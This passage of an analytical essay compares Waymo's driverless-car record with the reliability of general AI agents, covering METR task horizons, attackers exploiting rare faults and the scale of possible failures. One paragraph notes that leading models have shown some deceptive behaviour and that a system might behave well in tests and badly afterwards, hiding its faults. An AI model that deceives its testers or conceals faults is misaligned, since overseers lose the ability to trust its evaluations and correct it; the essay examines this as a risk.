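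Narayanan and Kapoor also expect this slowness to protect people, since a system would have to work reliably in less critical settings before anyone trusted it with important decisions. Waymo's freeway service is a partial counterexample, because years of good driving on ordinary streets were poor evidence of how its cars would handle closed freeway lanes, but regulators and the company stopped the service before anyone was hurt. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the essayist oliviahelens accepts that the reliability gap exists and that safety-critical fields adopt AI slowly, but thinks Narayanan and Kapoor still understate AI's impact.

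In early 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano bet at even odds that the public would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten American cities by July 2023. That April he put the chance at 60%. He also made about a dozen similar bets. He lost the ten-city bet because only Phoenix clearly qualified, as he explains in *Self driving car bets* (2023). With hindsight he would have given the ten cities a 30% to 40% chance, though he thought 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%.

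In the comments on the post, Christiano said he would take the same bet again for July 2028. His median guess was that ten of the 50 largest cities would have a service by around the start of 2026. Waymo was running driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas by November 2026, so the ten-city mark has probably been met, roughly three years after his original 2023 deadline and within a year of his revised guess.

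Christiano drew a limited lesson from losing. He accepts that there is a big gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough", and that outsiders underestimate it throughout machine learning. But he says that expecting reliability to hold back AI everywhere is "overindexing on a single example". He argues that driving is unusual among human jobs because most of it is easy and the main skill is not failing in the rare dangerous moments, whereas software engineers can write tests and check their work before anyone relies on it. He also doubts that driving is so easy that AI should solve it long before engineering or science, because evolution made people very good at seeing and reacting quickly. He gave a 30% chance that by July 2033 AI would be as economically useful as cheap simulations of human experts.

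Karpathy disagrees with him about software. He told Patel that the large gap between a demonstration and a product, which the "march of nines" describes, exists wherever failure has serious consequences, including in professional code. A security hole could leak the personal details of hundreds of millions of people, and he called the possible damage "almost unbounded". He also thinks general software engineering has more ways to fail than driving, which is one task among thousands. But he granted that companies can deploy software far faster than anything physical. By March 2026, Karpathy had stopped writing code by hand, according to *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026). That is a large change in five months, although a programmer who still checks an agent's work is supervising it, much as a safety driver supervises a car.

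### Where the likeness breaks down

A driverless fleet repeats one task millions of times, which gives engineers many chances to find each fault. AI in a call centre has the same advantage, and may gain experience faster than cars do. A general system divides its experience among many different jobs. Suppose a system has 1,000 faults in each kind of work and has done 100 million tasks. If all the tasks were of one kind, Bishop and Bloomfield's formula would give an upper limit of 3.7 failures per million tasks. If the tasks were split evenly among 1,000 kinds of work with no faults in common, the limit would be 3.7 per thousand. Real kinds of work share many faults, so the actual difference is smaller. Surprises should still be more frequent, and so more damaging, in work that a system seldom does.

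When a car's software can't resolve a situation, it can usually stop, but it may block a street. A software agent can stop with less disruption by asking its user a question. People can also discard a bad draft, whereas Thirumalai told Axios that a car has no "refresh". Surprises should therefore do less damage wherever someone reviews the output before it takes effect. They could do more if an agent can send money or delete records, because it may stop halfway through or do something that nobody can reverse. Stopping also helps only when the system recognises that it is unsure. Waymo's cars kept driving in the closed freeway lanes, and an overconfident agent would also carry on.

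Waymo was able to withdraw its freeway service. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can cut off access even more quickly, which should make surprises less damaging if someone notices them in time. Cutting off access becomes harder once customers depend on the model and have no staff left to do the work without it. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), others can keep running their copies even if the developer withdraws the model. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention that one misbehaving agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause enormous data loss. That would resemble Waymo's failure in the San Francisco power cut, on a much larger scale.

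Driving also has unusually good records. A crash is easy to see, and companies must report the serious ones. In many other fields nobody has to report an AI system's mistakes, and some mistakes are hard to recognise. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast cars with social media, where researchers still dispute whether recommendation algorithms cause the harms blamed on them. They also describe a sepsis-detection tool, sold by the health-records company Epic, that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tests partly gave it the answer. Even when an organisation finds such a fault, privacy concerns may keep it from sharing the data that others need to fix their own systems. Faults should therefore last longer outside driving and cause more harm before anyone fixes them.

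Hardly anyone is trying to make a driverless car crash. Some people do disable robotaxis by putting traffic cones on them, and Karpathy expects other AI systems to face similar interference. Fraudsters and hackers have much stronger motives to attack those systems. A fault that ordinary users trigger once in a million uses looks negligible, but an attacker who discovers the trigger can use it every time. The average failure rate is therefore a bad guide to the danger, and surprises become much more damaging. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do. This works only if the defenders search first and can repair what they find.

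A related worry is that a system might behave well in tests and badly afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have shown some deceptive behaviour, though they regard it as an engineering problem. Waymo's cars have given no sign of hiding faults from the company, so the driving record provides no evidence about how well testing works on a system that hides its faults.

### How far reliability lags behind in AI agents

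METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its 80% horizon, the length it completes four times out of five, is always shorter. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the 50% horizon at 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for its later Claude Opus 4.5, with a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. The 80% horizon therefore seems to be growing more slowly, but the comparison is rough because METR lowered some of its recent values between the two estimates.

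The lag becomes clearer if we model the chance of success on a task of length L as

p(L) = 1 / (1 + (L/h)^k)

where h is the 50% horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is five hours and k is 0.86, a value chosen for illustration. The 80% horizon is then one hour, and the 99% horizon is less than a minute and a half. If all the horizons doubled every four months, the agent would need about nine months to do five-hour tasks 80% of the time and about two and a half years to do them 99% of the time.

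Even an 80% success rate falls short of Karpathy's first nine. But failing one of METR's tests may only mean leaving a task unfinished, so these failures aren't comparable with crashes. The horizons are good evidence that agents can complete long tasks well before they can complete them dependably, but weak evidence about rare and dangerous mistakes, which would hardly affect an 80% success rate.

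### Succeeding despite surprises

The driving record can also support optimism about AI. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026) cites Waymo's 94% reduction in serious-injury crashes and argues that people judge machines against an idealised picture of their own driving. Waymo achieved that reduction even though its cars kept failing in unexpected ways. According to the news site Semafor, a 2017 RAND report found that releasing driverless cars slightly better than human drivers, rather than waiting for much better ones, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

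The driving record is a strong argument for AI systems whose individual mistakes do limited damage, such as software that reads X-rays one patient at a time. It is weaker when a single failure could be enormous. Suppose people doing some job cause 100 deaths a year, and an AI system that replaces them causes five, but also has a one in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills a million. There is a 99% chance that its first ten years would look excellent, but it would cause about 1,005 deaths a year on average. A crash involving one car can't kill a million people, so Waymo's observed average is a better guide to its long-run risk than this system's would be.

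General models may also cope with new situations better than driving software does. Patel raised this objection with Karpathy, saying that much of the decade spent on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which language models now get with almost no extra work. Bringing AI into a new field might then be like taking today's cars to another city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy wasn't sure how much language models get without extra work, and thought they still made too many mistakes for the comparison to hold.

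Model size gives Patel some support. The largest driving model in Waymo's scaling study had 118 million parameters, while Thirumalai speaks of general models with trillions. A car has to react within a fraction of a second using its onboard computer, so its software can't simply be made thousands of times larger. An agent working on a legal document can take minutes to think. The driving record may therefore understate how well a large model can reason through something new.

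But Waymo already uses a model built with Gemini to interpret some unusual scenes, and in a May 2026 crash one of its cars still drove on when traffic hid the police officer who had stopped it. Waymo hasn't said whether that model contributed to the decision. If it did, the crash is evidence against Patel's view, because he expects general models to have the kind of common sense needed to remember that the officer was still there.
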